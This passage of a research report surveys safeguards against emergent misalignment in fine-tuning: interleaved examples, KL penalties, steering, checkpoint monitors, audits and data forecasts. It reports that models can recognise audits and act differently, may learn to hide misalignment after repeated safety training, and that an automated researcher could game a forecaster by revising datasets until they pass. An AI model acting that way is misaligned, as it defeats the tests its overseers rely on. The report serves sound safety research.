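where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps very low losses from distorting the ranking. If a response has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model would find the response unnatural, so training on it should pull the model away from misalignment. Many of the top candidates were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the researchers removed responses that began with phrases such as an apology.

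They tested the safeguards on four datasets of about 5,400 training examples each: insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The figures below are averages over the four datasets for Qwen2.5-7B. All interleaving results use 5 percent extra data.

| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
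|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving, chosen examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

A safeguard that blocks bad legal advice may also block harmless but unusual lessons, so Kaczér and colleagues rate a safeguard higher if the model still learns the behaviour in the customer's data. The KL penalty blocked learning on an invented arithmetic task in which the usual symbols had new meanings. Accuracy on the three versions with changed symbols reached 30 to 38 percent with ordinary training but stayed at 1 percent or less with the penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, which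 the model barely knew.

Preventive steering interfered badly with reinforcement learning. Training on maths problems normally raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 66 to 91 percent. With weak steering towards evil, accuracy stayed at 66 percent, and with stronger steering it fell to 38 percent. Interleaving and inoculation prompting caused no such loss.

Interleaving with chosen examples looks like the best option for a provider that doesn't know what its customers will send. The misaligned models used to choose the examples had never trained on the dataset under test, and the method still worked on insecure code when those models had trained only on bad advice. Adding 5 percent more data to each of 10,000 equal-sized jobs would require as much extra training as 500 more jobs. Interleaving only in the 3,040 flagged jobs would reduce this to 152, but would leave the 30 missed jobs unprotected.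 Most providers would probably do better to protect every job.

Models trained on the medical data with chosen examples still gave misaligned answers to 52 percent of medical questions, about the same as without a safeguard, so the safeguard doesn't replace a filter for dangerous content. Kaczér and colleagues ran most of the comparisons only once, and measured general misalignment with eight questions in three formats. They didn't test whether the added examples would prevent an unusual side effect, such as a nineteenth-century persona. There is little reason to expect they would, because the researchers chose the examples for being unlike the responses of harmful models.

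### Trial runs and early checkpoints

A provider can also train briefly and look for warning signs. If it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model made at intervals during training, it can test them and stop a bad run early. This takes more compute than reading the data, but the evidence comes from the actual model and data.

Some failures may be early signs of others. A later paper with the same title as Betley and colleagues' original, *Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed medical or maths data and tested it at every checkpoint. With the medical data, the model began to invent more facts about 18 to 22 checkpoints before it showed malicious traits. With the maths data, it also invented more facts but never showed malicious traits. A provider concerned only with malice would therefore have stopped the maths run unnecessarily if it stopped every run at the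 first rise in invented facts, though it might reasonably object to the invented facts themselves.

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, built from seven trait directions, identified misaligned checkpoints more accurately, but it needs access to activations and to earlier runs for calibration. Very short runs can also miss an effect. Models trained on only 500 examples of insecure code showed little misalignment, so a provider that first trained on a tenth of that dataset might have approved the rest. Training a small model on the full dataset avoids that problem, but it is least reliable for the side effects that readers of the data also miss.

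Whether a forecast is worth making depends on the size of the job. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples is quick, and the provider has to train the model for the customer anyway. Wang and colleagues' activation method takes a tenth to a quarter as long as training, so it saves little time if the provider then trains and tests the model regardless. A forecast could save much more time before a training run that takes weeks. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting from early checkpoints in such runs, so that a developer wouldn't have to finish each one, but they haven't tried it.

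### Audits after training

Testing the finished model remains the most direct check. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.8, for example, consisted of about 2,600 investigations, most with many separate conversations. Few providers could afford to do this for every customer's model, which is one reason to use a forecast to decide where to test more thoroughly.

A capable model may recognise an audit as a test and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 4.8 before release, found that the model could tell real usage from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79 percent accuracy, up from 68 percent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found only modest changes in behaviour when it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, so recognising tests probably didn't distort the results much. A forecast made from the data before training avoids the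 problem, because there is no trained model yet to recognise a test.

Developers often respond to a failed audit with more safety training and then test again. Chen and colleagues argue that if developers repeat this many times, the model may learn to pass those particular tests, or even to hide its misalignment. Changing the data before training carries less of this risk, but the developer still needs an audit afterwards to check whether the forecast was right.

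### Automated research and outside assessment

Chen and colleagues think forecasts will matter most when AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments, because there may be no person watching for a misaligned model. An automated researcher could check each dataset before training on it. At the error rate in the earlier example, it would flag about 300 of every 1,000 harmless experiments, too many for a person to review. It could handle most of these alarms automatically, for instance by adding examples of good behavior or testing the model in isolation.

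A greater danger is that the AI system will learn to satisfy the forecaster. If it keeps revising a dataset until the forecast looks safe, some of the final datasets will be harmful ones that the forecaster misses. The search by Ye and colleagues has already produced many such datasets. Chen and colleagues propose using their forecaster to train a model that writes safe training data, which would carry the same risk. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping a second forecaster that the search never uses, and by training on a random sample of the approved datasets and checking the results.

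Forecasts could also help outsiders check a company's training. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has called for independent assessments of training runs, and a proposal called Plan A would have companies publish their training data but keep their models' weights private. Without the weights, an assessor couldn't use trait directions or measure distances in the model's activations, but could use the combined forecaster, which needs only the data, the untrained model's answers to some questions, and records of other training runs. The company would have to let the assessor question the untrained model, which it may never have released.

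The assessor would also need proof that the company trained on exactly the data it published, since leaving out fewer than a hundred examples could hide the cause of a side effect.
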